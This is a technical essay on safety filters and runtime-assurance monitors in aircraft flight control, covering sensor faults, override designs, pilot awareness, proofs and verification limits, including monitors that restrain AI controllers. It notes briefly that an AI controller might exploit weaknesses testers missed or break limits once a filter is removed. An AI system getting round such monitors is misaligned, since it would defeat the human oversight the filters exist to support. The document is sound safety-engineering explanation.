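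The jump from 2.3 to 50.6 degrees was also implausibly fast. The computers read the sensors 25 times a second, so a change that large between two readings implies a rotation of about 1,200 degrees per second. The ATSB says the features that could have prevented the accident or reduced its effects include limits on how fast each input can change and a comparison with pitch. A simple range check in the data unit would have missed the spikes because they were within the allowed range.

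Checking the rate of change would not have helped on the 737 MAX, because the angle-of-attack sensor's error was roughly constant. Comparing the sensor's reading with pitch and flight path could have exposed an error of 20 degrees.

Such a comparison has to allow for wind. A vertical gust of 10 meters per second changes the angle of attack by about 2.4 degrees at 240 meters per second, but by about 8 degrees at an approach speed of 70 meters per second. The threshold therefore has to be looser near the ground, where the aircraft has the least room to recover from a false activation.

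Corrupted memory needs a different check. The simplest adds one bit to each word of data so that the number of ones is always even. A single flipped bit makes the number odd, so the computer can detect the error. Codes with more check bits can also locate and correct the flipped bit. The two data units known to have produced spikes on A330s lacked this error correction, which the manufacturer added to units built after 2002. The ATSB could not establish whether particle strikes had caused those spikes, but it warned in 2011 that certification rules contained no specific requirements for such strikes.

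SIDC reports that during a solar storm two weeks after the JetBlue incident, radiation experts estimated that aircraft memory could suffer about 60 errors per hour per gigabyte. At that rate, a computer with one megabyte of memory would have an error about every 17 hours.

### Limits on authority and repetition

Designers can also limit how much harm a filter does when it acts on bad data. Boeing's redesigned MCAS can activate only once each time the angle of attack becomes high, and it cannot move the stabilizer further than the pilots can counteract by pulling on the column. With these limits, the Lion Air crew would have faced one unwanted nose-down movement and been able to hold the nose up.

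On the A330, the 10-degree elevator command was close to the most that the two functions could produce together. A larger spike would have done less harm, because the computers would have switched off the angle-of-attack protection if the average had exceeded 30 degrees, leaving only the other function's 6-degree command. That would have taken a reading of about 58 degrees from sensor 1.

Designers can also limit a filter by having it act only when the danger persists. Below 500 feet, the A330's angle-of-attack protection waited until the reading had been high for 2 seconds. No spike from a single unit could last that long, because the computers rejected the unit after 1 second. The same delay at cruising altitude would have removed 4 of the 10 degrees, but it would also have delayed the response to a real stall.

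Limiting a filter's authority can undermine its mathematical guarantees. The proof for blending requires the recovery maneuver to make up the entire command at the edge of the safe set. If a designer caps the maneuver's share at 80 percent to protect the pilot from bad data, the proof no longer holds. Auto GCAS needs its full 5 g for the same reason, so its designers instead made the system monitor the health of its components and let the pilot end the maneuver.

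### Different computers

The A330 has three primary and two secondary flight control computers, and the two groups have different hardware and software. Each computer also calculates its commands in two separate channels and compares the results. Different teams wrote the software for the two channels, so a coding mistake by one team should produce a mismatch. But both teams worked from the same specification, and the comparison did not catch the error on Qantas 72 because it was in that specification.

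The channels eventually disagreed because they sampled the spikes at slightly different moments. This mismatch caused the first primary computer to lose control of the elevators, but only after that computer had pitched the aircraft down. The computer that took over used the same algorithm and caused the second pitch-down. The accumulated faults then put the aircraft into alternate law, which has no angle-of-attack protection of this kind. Comparing the channels therefore could not prevent the accident, but it made further pitch-downs of the same size unlikely. A backup with an independently designed algorithm, such as the A320's, would not have reacted to the spikes in this way.

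Redundant computers are better suited to handling a flipped bit, which normally affects only one of them. In the JetBlue case, one ELAC probably took over from the other, but the aircraft still pitched down for several seconds. A backup has to detect the fault and take over before the control surface moves far enough to hurt anyone.

### A safe way to switch off

The first pitch-down came two minutes after the first spikes, and the Qantas crew could have prevented it by switching off the air data from unit 1. But they received no message to do this, and they were dealing with a stream of false warnings. The ATSB did not expect any crew to find the solution in that time. Airbus issued a procedure for the fault within days. When another Qantas A330 had the same fault in December 2008, the crew switched off the unit's air data after 28 seconds and the aircraft did not pitch down.

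On the 737 MAX, pilots could stop MCAS by cutting power to the stabilizer motor. The crew that flew the Lion Air aircraft on its previous flight did this and landed safely. The Ethiopian crew also cut the power, but by then the stabilizer was tilted nose-down and they could not move it back with the manual wheel. A safe cutoff switch therefore has to reverse what the system has done, or at least leave the crew able to reverse it. A switch would not have helped in the JetBlue case, because the pitch-down was over within five seconds.

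A human pilot can still fly the aircraft after a faulty filter is switched off. But if an uncertified AI controller is flying, switching off the filter would remove the only assured protection, so the switch would have to disconnect the controller too, as the X-62A's safety trips do. The pilot or backup system that takes over must be able to fly without the faulty data.

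## Override, pilot awareness and human oversight

The pilot normally decides whether to switch off a filter, because aviation law puts one person in charge of each aircraft. US flight rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and the final authority over its operation, and they let the pilot break any of those rules as far as an emergency requires. A hard limit in the flight control software applies even in an emergency. But filters exist for the moments when the pilot is wrong, disoriented or unconscious, and a filter that always gave way to the pilot would be useless then.

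The legal rule rests on trust in the pilot's judgment. According to Costello's (2020) dissertation, US Navy engineers certify that a qualified pilot can fly the aircraft safely, and a commanding officer separately decides who is qualified, trusting that person to make good decisions when something goes wrong. With a filter, engineers make some of those decisions years before the flight. In the World Economic Forum's *When machines can make mid-flight decisions* (2026), Eding Yi points out that the person responsible on paper may have lacked the time, knowledge or means to change what happened. The Qantas pilots were in that position for the 1.8 seconds when their sidesticks had no effect on pitch.

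### Four ways to divide authority

Designers have settled this conflict in four ways, which differ in what happens when the pilot and the filter disagree.

| Arrangement | Pilot right, filter wrong | Pilot wrong, filter right |
|---|---|---|
| No override (Airbus normal law) | The pilot cannot get the maneuver, as at Bilbao | The limit holds however hard the pilot pulls |
| Override by force (Boeing 777) | The pilot gets the maneuver by pulling harder | The force discourages the pilot, but a frightened pilot can pull through it |
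| Override by switch (Auto GCAS) | The pilot regains full control after using the switch | The filter has its full effect, unless the pilot has switched it off |
| Shrinking authority (Guardrails) | The pilot keeps a share of the command, which falls to almost nothing at the limit | The limit holds, though a harder push brings the aircraft closer to it |

An unconscious pilot normally applies no force and presses no switch, so all four arrangements leave the filter in control, and the choice between them matters only when the pilot is conscious.

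An override also has to work in time. Sherry (2025) defines the available window as the time from the event that calls for intervention to the hazard. The response time is the sum of the detection time, the reaction time and the machine's response time. At Bilbao the A320 hit the runway at about 1,200 feet per minute, and at that rate the last 50 feet take 2.5 seconds. If a pilot takes two seconds to realize that the filter is wrong and one to press a switch, and the aircraft takes another second to respond, the total is four seconds, which is too long for the override to take effect before touchdown.

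Force is the fastest way to override the filter because the pilot is already pulling on the controls and only has to pull harder, without first working out what is wrong. For the same reason, this method does the least to stop a pilot who has misunderstood the situation.

An F-16 pilot can use a switch to stop a single Auto GCAS recovery or to turn the system off in advance. Turning it off in advance is riskier, because a pilot who later loses consciousness cannot turn it back on.

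How easy it should be to override a filter depends on how often the filter, rather than the pilot, is wrong. Auto GCAS acts only after an attentive pilot would have pulled up, so if it activates, the pilot has probably missed something. When an angle-of-attack limit that reacts to gusts activates just above the runway, that is much weaker evidence of a pilot's mistake.

### How pilots learn that a filter is acting

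Pilots can feel an intervention through the controls, see it on a display or hear a warning. On the 777, the column gets heavier near the stall, so pilots feel the warning in the same control they use to make the correction. The resistance of an Airbus sidestick depends only on how far the pilot moves it, so it does not change near a limit. The two sidesticks are also not linked, so one pilot cannot easily tell what the other is commanding.

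The F-16's main cue is a pair of chevrons on the head-up display that move toward each other as the aircraft approaches the point at which Auto GCAS will take over. In *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) interviewed 15 test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base, who said the chevrons helped them anticipate the system. The chevrons show how much room is left before an intervention, whereas a sound that starts with the pull-up only signals that it has begun.

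Without a clear cue, pilots can be wrong about whether they or the system is flying. During flight tests of Auto GCAS, some pilots believed they had flown a recovery themselves, but the recorded data showed that the system had started it slightly before they did (Skoog and Hook, 2019, *Initial Investigations Into Alternate Certification Approaches Using Run-Time Assurance for Small Aircraft*). The mistake did no harm, because the pilots and the system were doing the same thing.

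NASA found the same confusion in tests on a small drone, where it mattered more because nobody is flying if the pilot misses a handover from the autopilot. Engineers deliberately fed the autopilot unreliable position data, and a monitor handed control to a human pilot whenever the position jumped too far between readings. This happened several times per flight, and it was sometimes unclear who was in control. After trying delayed alerts, the engineers concluded that the pilot needs a prompt and aggressive alert.

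### Air France flight 447

The crew of Air France flight 447 had to work out which protections they still had. Ice crystals blocked the A330's airspeed probes while the captain was resting and two copilots were at the controls. The autopilot disconnected and the flight controls switched to alternate law. About 11 seconds later, the copilot who was not flying said that they had lost the airspeed readings and read out the change of law.

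The display showed "PROT LOST", although the load factor cap still worked. The same message appears in the other versions of alternate law, which keep further protections. No message identified the conflicting airspeeds as the cause. The display showed a maximum speed but no minimum, which may have suggested that flying too fast was the main danger.

A stall warning sounded briefly a few seconds after the autopilot disconnected, and again at 46 seconds, when the aircraft was about to stall. Another alert was sounding for 34 of those 46 seconds. Neither copilot ever mentioned the stall warning. Investigators thought the pilot flying may have shared a common belief that the aircraft could not stall, in which case the warning would have made no sense to him. That belief is close to the truth in normal law.

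The recordings are not enough to confirm this explanation. He may instead have feared an overspeed, followed misleading guidance on his display or failed to take in the warning at all. But in earlier cases of lost airspeed readings, almost all the crews who heard a stall warning found it surprising and irrelevant.

The stick also gave no indication that the aircraft was slowing. As a conventional aircraft slows, the pilot has to keep pulling further back to hold altitude. In alternate law, the A330's computers make this correction, so the aircraft can slow to a stall without anyone touching the stick. Later the stall warning became misleading. The computers rejected the angle-of-attack readings whenever the measured airspeed fell below 60 knots, which silenced the warning during the stall. When the pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice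 he responded by raising the nose, and the warning stopped.

A pilot who doesn't know which law is active can't know whether pulling fully back is safe.

### F-16 pilots' trust in Auto GCAS

A filter that pilots can switch off protects them only while it is on. After the Air Force began installing Auto GCAS in 2014, AFRL psychologists tracked F-16 pilots' opinions of it for three years. *Trust Research in AFRL* (Lyons, 2021) reports the results.

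| Year of study | Surveyed | Interviewed | Had experienced an activation | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 142 | 168 | about 10% | Highly variable, moderate at best |
| 2 | 100 | 131 | about 20% | Moderate to high |
| 3 | 77 | 103 | about 34% | Very high and universal |

In the first year, pilots knew little about Auto-GCAS, and early errors added to their uncertainty. Some units flew with it switched off, and others turned it off for formation flights. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) analyzed interviews from that year, which were more encouraging. Pilots showed healthy skepticism, tended to blame faults on hardware and did not think less of the system for activating.

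The turning point came in the second year with the video of the unconscious student pilot's recovery. By the third year, almost everyone knew about the saves. Training also helped, because instructors had pilots practice with the function that manually triggers the same recovery, so they got to know the maneuver without coming close to a crash.

Test pilots had been most concerned about false alarms. They wanted proof that the system would not interfere, and they liked the recovery because it matched their own training. Squadron pilots were influenced more by stories of lives saved. A new kind of nuisance activation worried them in the second year, but their trust kept rising in the third because they understood the problem, could predict it, could control the system and knew that a fix was coming.

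The last of the three surveys had little more than half as many pilots as the first, and Lyons works for the laboratory that helped develop Auto GCAS. But the change is large and fits the order of events. It also agrees with *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025), which reviews more than 200 hours of test flights and treats trust as rising and falling with experience.

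Too little trust in automation can be fatal. ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021) cites a US Army Black Hawk helicopter that crashed in the Gulf of Mexico in 2015, killing 11 people. The crew became disoriented in fog at night shortly after takeoff. They had set up the automatic hover but engaged it far too late. The presentation also cites the long delay in fielding Auto GCAS as a case of deadly distrust.

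### Does a dependable filter invite riskier flying?

Lyons, Ho and colleagues warned of the opposite error, in which a pilot who believes that Auto GCAS will always help might fly more aggressively and use it as a combat tool. The chevrons could encourage this because they show how close the aircraft can get to the ground before the system acts. The system's designers assumed that pilots would fly as they had before Auto GCAS.

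Some evidence suggests that pilots did change how they flew. In the first-year interviews, Ho and colleagues found that the anticipation cue could alter how pilots fly on operations. Lyons reports that by the third year, pilots were using the chevrons in strafing practice and on operations. This could make strafing more dangerous if pilots delay the pull-up until the chevrons almost meet, or safer if they treat the converging chevrons as a signal to stop the attack, but Lyons does not report which happened.

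The figures of 10 and 34 percent give the share of pilots who had ever experienced an activation. That share grows with time in service, so the rise is probably not evidence of riskier flying. If every pilot had a constant 13 percent chance of an activation each year, the share would be 13 percent after one year, 24 after two and 34 after three.

The lack of ground collisions among F-16s with Auto GCAS shows that any extra risk their pilots take has not outweighed the protection. Pilots could still be flying less carefully than before, with the filter catching most of the extra mistakes. Comparing activations per flight hour over several years would be a better test. If pilots have come to rely on the system, the danger is greatest when it is off or in standby. Similarly, an AI controller trained under a filter may break limits once the filter is removed.

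### When the pilot is the recovery

A project by NASA and the FAA reversed the roles, so that the monitor watches an autopilot and the pilot is the backup. The project aimed to get cheap autopilots into small aircraft. Loss of control causes more than 40 percent of fatal accidents in general aviation, which covers most private flying. An FAA and industry committee estimated that autopilots would halve such accidents at night and in cloud. But installing even a simple certified autopilot in a Cessna 182 cost $20,000 to $25,000, and some aircraft are worth less than that.

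Skoog and Hook describe a monitor called the Outer Loop Integrity Verifier, which would let owners use an uncertified autopilot. If the autopilot steers toward an unsafe state, the monitor disconnects it and returns control to the pilot. The safety argument rests on the pilot's legal responsibility for the aircraft and the training that goes with it. It also requires that the pilot have enough time to react, a condition not included in the law. Hook, Clark and colleagues (2016), in *Certification strategies using run-time safety assurance for part 23 autopilot systems*, add that a parachute could serve as the fallback if the pilot cannot recover.

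Reaction time makes the usable envelope smaller. Skoog and Hook illustrate this with an autopilot that controls only roll and must not let the bank exceed 90 degrees. The roll rate p dies away by itself, and the pilot can change it by up to 90 degrees per second squared:

dp/dt = −2p + u, with u between −90 and 90

When the monitor disconnects the autopilot, the aircraft is still rolling. If the pilot does nothing for t_r seconds and then applies full opposite control, the bank grows by a further

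Δφ = p/2 − 22.5 · ln(1 + p·e^(−2t_r)/45)

The first term is how far the aircraft would roll with no correction. The second is how much roll the correction prevents, and it shrinks quickly as the reaction time grows. The monitor has to disconnect the autopilot before the bank angle reaches 90° − Δφ. Skoog and Hook compared an instant correction, a half-second delay and no correction. The table applies their formula to three roll rates and adds a one-second delay.

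| Roll rate | Instant correction | After 0.5 s | After 1 s | No correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° per second | 86° | 80° | 77° | 75° |
| 60° per second | 79° | 69° | 64° | 60° |
| 90° per second | 70° | 57° | 50° | 45° |

With a perfect pilot and a roll rate of 60 degrees per second, the monitor could act at 79 degrees of bank instead of 60. A half-second delay removes more than half of that gain.

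Delay is less dangerous in this example than in a dive because the roll stops by itself. The F-16 in the earlier example, diving at 30 degrees, has to begin its recovery at least 237 meters above the ground. If a monitor handed control to a pilot who needed three seconds to understand the situation and pull up, it would have to do so 300 meters higher. Such a system would constantly interrupt ordinary low flying, which is why Auto GCAS flies the recovery itself.

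For a real aircraft, a Cessna R182, the project proposed very cautious limits as a starting point for discussion:

- a bank of no more than 30 degrees
- a pitch between 15 degrees up and 5 degrees down
- a load factor between 0.75 and 1.25 g
- at least 80 knots with the flaps up, about 20 knots above the stall

The load factor band is less than a tenth of what an ordinary light airplane can withstand. The monitor also warns the pilot 8 seconds before the aircraft would reach a speed limit and disconnects the autopilot at 5 seconds. If the aircraft is losing 2 knots per second, the warning comes at 96 knots and the autopilot disconnects at 90. These limits barely restrict an autopilot that flies gentle climbs and turns, but they would make a dogfighting AI useless.

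Half a second is also optimistic. Skoog and Hook chose it for demonstration, and it suits a pilot who is already watching, but people are poor at monitoring. In the experiment described in *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble*, participants monitored an autopilot that steered a simulated drone around obstacles. The autopilot made the wrong choice in 7 percent of trials in one condition and 40 percent in the other, but participants' minds wandered regardless of its reliability, so making an autopilot less reliable would not keep its supervisor alert.

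Flight 447 illustrates a general danger of handing control from automation to pilots. The aircraft was in level cruise when the autopilot disconnected, and it left its flight envelope within a minute. The pilots had time to react, but they did not understand what had happened. Sherry uses a similar case, with frozen airspeed probes, to show how automation can leave pilots with a problem that neither it nor they can identify.

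### Non-pilots working with an automated pilot

Future crews may include people who cannot fly at all. At Georgia Tech, Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues, in *Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews*, put such people in a simulator with an automated pilot. Their task was to identify ships along a coast while keeping the aircraft out of range of armed enemy ships. *Run Time Assurance and Human AI Fluency* (Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues, 2024) gives the full design. Of the 27 participants, 22 had no flight experience. Each flew eight missions, with 10 or 20 ships and four ways of sharing authority:

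- The automated pilot followed a search pattern and accepted every waypoint the person entered.
- It could accept or refuse the person's waypoints.
- It avoided enemy ships by itself, using a control barrier function filter, and blended the person's waypoints with its own route.
- It suggested better search patterns, which the person could accept or veto.

With 10 ships, participants took almost no damage with or without the filter. With 20, the filter reduced the damage but lengthened the missions. It also made results more consistent. On a 0-to-1 scale combining damage and time, the middle half of participants' scores spanned 0.057 with the filter and 0.163 without it.

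The filter sometimes failed when there were many ships, because their danger zones overlapped and no command satisfied every constraint. The automated pilot gave no warning and flew on into the danger zone, and the aircraft took damage unless the participant rerouted it. At least five of the damage scores came from such failures, a large number for 27 participants. Participants said afterwards that they trusted the system less, and most said they would not have relied on it near enemy ships in real life.

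After each mission, the researchers asked a question to test what the participant had noticed. In the missions with 20 ships, 19 people (70.3 percent) answered correctly without the filter and 12 (44.4 percent) with it. Agbeyibor and colleagues conclude that awareness fell as automation increased, but the question asked with the filter may have been harder. With the filter, participants had to name the emptiest quarter of the search area, and without it they had to say how many red targets had appeared. Eye tracking found no significant difference in where people looked. The unnoticed filter failures are better evidence that people had stopped checking.

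Participants were frustrated when the automated pilot changed their inputs without explanation. Agbeyibor and colleagues found that, with 20 ships, participants were most aware when they had to approve or veto suggestions. People evidently stay better informed when they make a decision than when they watch one being made, as long as they have time to decide. Most participants were students and the aircraft model was simplified, so the effects may differ in size for trained crews.

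### Oversight of split-second decisions

Auto GCAS acts less than a second before a pull-up would be too late. If it had to wait for the pilot's approval, most pilots could not respond in time. People therefore have to control such a filter before it intervenes, by setting its limits and deciding when it should be on, and afterwards, by examining what it did.

Yi proposes separating decisions that a machine could make alone from those that would need a person's confirmation and those that it could make immediately in an emergency, with people reviewing them later. The aircraft would record what information the software had, which alternatives it considered and why it chose one. The designers, manufacturers, operators and regulators who shaped the decision would share responsibility with the person expected to intervene. No international rule requires this system.

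Before the AFRL study, little was known about activations of the F-16's system outside flight testing. The researchers collected pilots' accounts and passed them to the engineers, who used them to improve the system. Later review like this can correct a filter that activates too often, but it comes too late for the first crew to encounter a rare fault. The pilot therefore also needs a way to stop the filter in flight, wherever there is time to use it.

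An AI controller gives the pilot a second system to supervise. The X-62A's safety pilots could concentrate on the AI, but a pilot in a combat aircraft flown by AI would have other work to do. *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (2026) treats dividing attention between monitoring the autonomy and those other tasks as a central problem. A filter can reduce the monitoring needed by ruling out certain failures, such as flying into the ground. The pilot still has to watch for failures the filter does not cover and know when the filter itself has stopped working.

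## Proving and testing that the limits hold

Pilots can stop watching for a hazard only if the filter reliably prevents it. The theorems behind safety filters are about equations, and they hold for a real aircraft only if every assumption in the table is true.

| Link | What the guarantee assumes | How engineers can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | Staying within them prevents the accident | Hazard analysis; review by pilots and other experts |
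| Model | The aircraft moves as the equations predict, to within a known error | Flight data; more detailed simulations |
| Recovery maneuver | It works from every state in the safe set | Proof for the model; test recoveries at the corners of the envelope |
| State estimate | Its error stays below a known bound | Sensor tests; deliberately injected faults |
| Software | It computes what the mathematics prescribes, on time | Code proofs and reviews; analysis of the longest running time |

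Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Gap*, wrote out such a chain for an optimizing filter around a neural network. It calls for 51 pieces of evidence, and only 11 are mathematical analysis, such as proofs or equations. Much of the rest supports the assumptions and includes expert reviews of the limits, tables of expected disturbances and simulations of how closely the aircraft follows its commands. The argument is a template, so whoever builds a filter still has to collect the evidence.

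Mathematics is least useful for choosing the limits. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish verification, which means checking that engineers built the system correctly, from validation, which means checking that they built the right system. For example, a filter could provably keep the load factor below 4 g and still let a slow aircraft stall.

The recovery maneuver is easier to check, because a filter that simulates it in flight tests each state as it arises. Designers then need to prove only that the aircraft can continue safely from the backup set, where the simulation ends. For Guardrails, whose recovery ends when the aircraft has turned 180 degrees, Singletary and colleagues' example formula checks only the heading. An aircraft could have the right heading and still be descending, so proving that it will stay above the altitude floor requires another condition.

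### From a simplified model to the aircraft

Filters use simplified models of the aircraft because detailed ones are too slow to simulate in flight and too complicated for proofs. A guarantee for the simplified model carries over to the real aircraft if the tracking error, the difference between the commanded and actual motion, is small enough.

Molnar, Cosner and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Free Safety-Critical Control for Robotic Systems*, prove a basic version of this result. Like one of the geofencing filters described earlier, theirs gives an existing controller a safe velocity to follow. Suppose the tracking error starts at E and shrinks at least as fast as e^(−kt), where k measures how quickly the controller corrects errors. The CBF condition lets the margin h shrink at a rate of up to α·h, so in the worst case

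dh/dt = −α·h − E·e^(−kt)

If h is a distance, solving this equation shows that the margin never becomes negative as long as

k > α and h(0) ≥ E/(k − α)

Besides a fast enough controller, the aircraft therefore needs some distance in reserve when the error begins.

In the altitude ceiling example, a gust might leave the aircraft climbing 40 feet per second faster than the filter commands. The controller corrects errors at a rate of k = 0.5 per second.

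| α (per second) | Distance below ceiling at which the filter starts to limit a climb of 50 ft/s | Reserve needed for the gust |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 500 ft | 100 ft |
| 0.2 | 250 ft | 133 ft |
| 0.4 | 125 ft | 400 ft |
| 0.5 | 100 ft | No reserve is large enough |

A small α makes the filter intervene early but keeps the reserve small. At α = 0.4, the filter would wait until the aircraft was 125 feet below the ceiling, far too late to guarantee safety in such a gust. When Molnar, Cosner and colleagues simulated a simple vehicle steering around two obstacles, it likewise stayed safe with α at 0.1 and 0.2 per second but not at 0.5 or 1. They suggest starting with α near zero and raising it gradually.

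*Safety of Layered Control Systems via Control Barrier Morphisms* (Ames, Moeller and colleagues, 2026) derives this kind of result from a general theory of stacked controllers. Each layer has its own safety certificate, and the certificates must be consistent about the signal that passes between layers. The theory could help with aircraft, whose control systems have several layers. However, the worked example allows commands to be as large as necessary, while an aircraft's controls have limits.

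In *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs via Reduced Order Models*, Molnar and Ames (2023) handle limited controls by combining the simplified model with a simulated recovery. If the tracking error decays quickly enough, the aircraft stays safe with a margin that shrinks with the error. They also cover the more realistic case in which some error always remains.

Suppose the aircraft can always climb up to 5 feet per second faster than commanded. With α = 0.1 per second, the ordinary filter could let it drift 5/0.1 = 50 feet above the ceiling. Molnar and Ames add a term to the condition:

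dh/dt ≥ −α·h + σ·‖∇h‖²

where the designer chooses σ. After any initial error has died away, the aircraft can exceed the limit by at most E²/(4σα), where E is now the largest remaining error. With σ = 2.5 feet per second that is 25 feet, and with σ = 25 it is 2.5 feet. But when there is no error, a pilot pushing against the ceiling levels off σ/α below it, which is 25 feet in the first case and 250 in the second. Greater certainty about the limit costs usable airspace.

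Near the limit, the extra term may also make the condition too strict for any available command to satisfy. Molnar and Ames therefore let the software violate it at a high penalty. They leave to future work a version that is both provably safe and always solvable. They demonstrated their approach in a simulation of a four-legged robot with 36 state variables, which followed a model with only three and walked around an obstacle.

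All these results need a bound on the tracking error. *Safety-Critical Controller Synthesis with Reduced-Order Models* (2024) lists several ways to calculate one, including Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. Engineers can also measure the error in flight, but then the bound covers only the conditions they tested.

Such theorems do not automatically apply to Guardrails, although Singletary and colleagues argue that they can provide practical assurance for it too. The theorems cover commands that satisfy the CBF conditions, and the blending rule does not check those conditions. The F-16 paper also describes the load factor overshoots as "fractions of a g", which is too vague to use in a theorem that requires a specific number.

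### What a margin costs

As in the earlier example, an overshoot of 0.3 g means commands can't exceed 3.7 g if the limit is 4 g. If the undershoot is equally large, commands must be at least 0.5 g to respect the lower limit of 0.2 g. The range of allowed commands shrinks from 3.8 g to 3.2 g, or by 16 percent.

The engineers have to measure the worst overshoot, not a typical one. If the overshoot is 10 percent of the jump in load factor, a pull from 1 to 4 g overshoots by 0.3 g. With the cap lowered by that amount to 3.7 g, a pull that starts at 0.2 g overshoots by 0.35 g and reaches 4.05 g, still slightly above the 4 g limit.

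Adding a margin to one limit can also weaken the protection of another. With a cap of 3.7 g, an aircraft in the 75-degree bank that Guardrails used would sink. The steepest level turn would be at about 74 degrees of bank, and at 200 meters per second its radius would be 1,145 meters instead of the 1,053 possible at 4 g, so the filter would have to start turning away from a geofence about 90 meters earlier.

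### Wind, sensor errors and probabilities

A filter that simulates its recovery in still air mispredicts the aircraft's path in wind. *Disturbance-Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2024) addresses this by tightening the safety margins to allow for the worst possible disturbance. In a spacecraft simulation, the craft exceeded its rotation limit with the standard filter but not with the robust one.

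Preparing for the worst wind at every moment wastes airspace on calm days. Van Wijk, Daş and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Estimators for Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions*, instead estimate the disturbance by comparing the vehicle's motion with the model's prediction. If the disturbance never exceeds D and never changes faster than r, the estimate's error after t seconds is at most

D·e^(−Lt) + (r/L)·(1 − e^(−Lt))

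where L sets how quickly the estimator reacts. For a wind of up to 25 meters per second that changes by at most 0.5 meters per second every second, an estimator with L = 1 per second reduces the possible error from 25 to about 0.7 meters per second within five seconds.

The filter still needs some margin because the future wind is unknown and the filter holds its wind estimate constant while predicting the recovery. In 18 seconds, roughly the time it takes to fly half of a 180-degree turn at 60 degrees of bank, this wind could change by 9 meters per second. The proof also fails if either bound is wrong, and a sharp gust could easily exceed the assumed rate of change. Van Wijk and colleagues have tested the method in simulation, and the simple estimator they describe assumes that the state is known perfectly.

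*Sensor-Based Safety-Critical Control Using an Incremental Control Barrier Function Formulation* (2024) relaxes the assumption that the state is known exactly. Its filter adds margins for sensor errors and for errors in a simplified model. Both kinds of error must have known bounds, so the filter does not protect against a broken sensor.

A filter can use a probabilistic bound where no certain one exists. In *Towards Data-Driven Model-Free Safety-Critical Control*, Shen, Kim and Sloth (2025) estimate from data how fast a robot's built-in controller corrects errors. They then calculate a confidence bound on how often the controller is slower than that and include it in the safety condition. The method worked on a robot arm. Getting enough data would be difficult for aircraft, because even 10,000 independent measurements without a violation would show, with 95 percent confidence, only that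 the violation rate is below about 3 in 10,000. The result would apply only to conditions like those in the data.

### What formal proofs have covered

Formal methods use software to check a proof step by step or to search a model for violations. They have produced results for aircraft collision avoidance, but each result covers only part of the chain.

ACAS X advises airline pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft, choosing its advice from a large table calculated in advance. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X* (2015), Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues used a theorem prover to establish the positions and speeds from which each kind of advice keeps two aircraft apart. They then compared the table with these safe regions and found some questionable advice that fell outside them. The proof did not show that the whole system was safe. It assumed that the pilot follows the advice promptly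 and that the other aircraft moves predictably, and it left out sensor errors.

Ground collision avoidance is harder to analyze because the recovery involves the aircraft's full motion. *Verification Challenges in F-16 Ground Collision Avoidance and Other Automated Maneuvers* (Heidlauf, Collins and colleagues, 2018) offers a public F-16 model with 16 continuous variables as a test problem for verification tools. The model uses a simple recovery autopilot rather than the Air Force's Auto GCAS software, so a proof about the model would not certify the system in service.

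Other proofs concern the code. NASA's Copilot tool turns a short specification of a monitor into a program, and a companion tool checks that the program matches the specification. This catches errors introduced in the translation, but if the specification sets the wrong threshold, the monitor will still pass.

Code can also be correct but too slow, so Rowanhill and colleagues ask for documented delays, an analysis of how much computation the filter needs, and checks that it remains stable when it updates at intervals. The proof by Ames and colleagues assumes continuous control in its aircraft-like example, so an engineer applying it would also need this evidence.

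### Why flight hours cannot settle rare failures

If failures occur at random at a rate r per hour, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−rT). To support the regulators' limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours with 95 percent confidence, a fleet has to fly without any such failure for

T = ln(20)/10⁻⁹ ≈ 3 billion hours

A thousand aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year each would take a thousand years to accumulate the required 3 billion hours without a failure. If one failure occurred, the requirement would rise to about 4.7 billion hours. A software change could make the earlier hours irrelevant. Even if Airbus's fly-by-wire fleet had flown its first 40 million hours without a particular kind of failure, that record would only support a claim that the failure rate is below about 75 per billion hours.

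Engineers can reduce the amount of testing required by testing emergencies instead of hours of ordinary flight. If a pilot needs the filter once in 100,000 hours and the filter fails in one of 10,000 emergencies, it will fail when needed about once in a billion hours. Supporting the one-in-10,000 figure takes about 30,000 successful recoveries, which is feasible in simulation. But the simulated emergencies have to resemble real ones, and the simulator has to reproduce the faults that matter.

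This approach suits a rarely used filter such as Auto GCAS much better than one that restrains an AI controller. If the controller depends on the filter ten times an hour, the filter must fail no more than once in ten billion interventions, and supporting that claim would take about 30 billion trials. Tests of emergencies also don't cover unwanted activations, which can happen at any time, as on Qantas flight 72.

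Adversarial flight tests are a direct way to look for faults. In the Guardrails tests, pilots deliberately pushed against several limits at once, which might not happen in years of ordinary flying. Such a test can quickly disprove a claim that the filter always works or expose a bad model, as happened with the load factor overshoots. It cannot give a failure rate for normal service, because the pilots chose the conditions. The pilots also tested only the weaknesses they could think of, and an AI controller might find others.

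### The Have Leash hazard analysis

Many accidents involve parts that all work as designed but interact badly. Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a method for finding such interactions. Analysts draw the people, computers and aircraft as a network of commands and feedback. For each signal, they ask when it would be dangerous to send it, omit it, send it too early or too late, or continue it for too long. They then write requirements to prevent those cases.

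Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues used STPA on Have Leash, their planned test in which a neural network flies a wingman into formation under a filter. They began with five unacceptable losses:

- death or injury
- damage on the ground
- damage to the aircraft
- entry into prohibited airspace
- failure of the mission

From these they derived six hazards. Four are physical: getting too close to another aircraft or the terrain, losing control, leaving the permitted airspace, and maneuvering too violently for the pilot or the structure. The other two are losing the test data and failing to carry out the plan, which count as hazards because either would mean flying the risky test again.

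The analysis found problems that a proof about the filter would miss. The crew may need to change the geofence during the flight, and the new fence could be placed so that no command would keep the aircraft inside it. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues therefore require a check of each new fence before it reaches the filter, and they allow the crew to change it only while the safety pilot is flying. A similar check ensures that the aircraft starts each test far enough from the fence and the leader.

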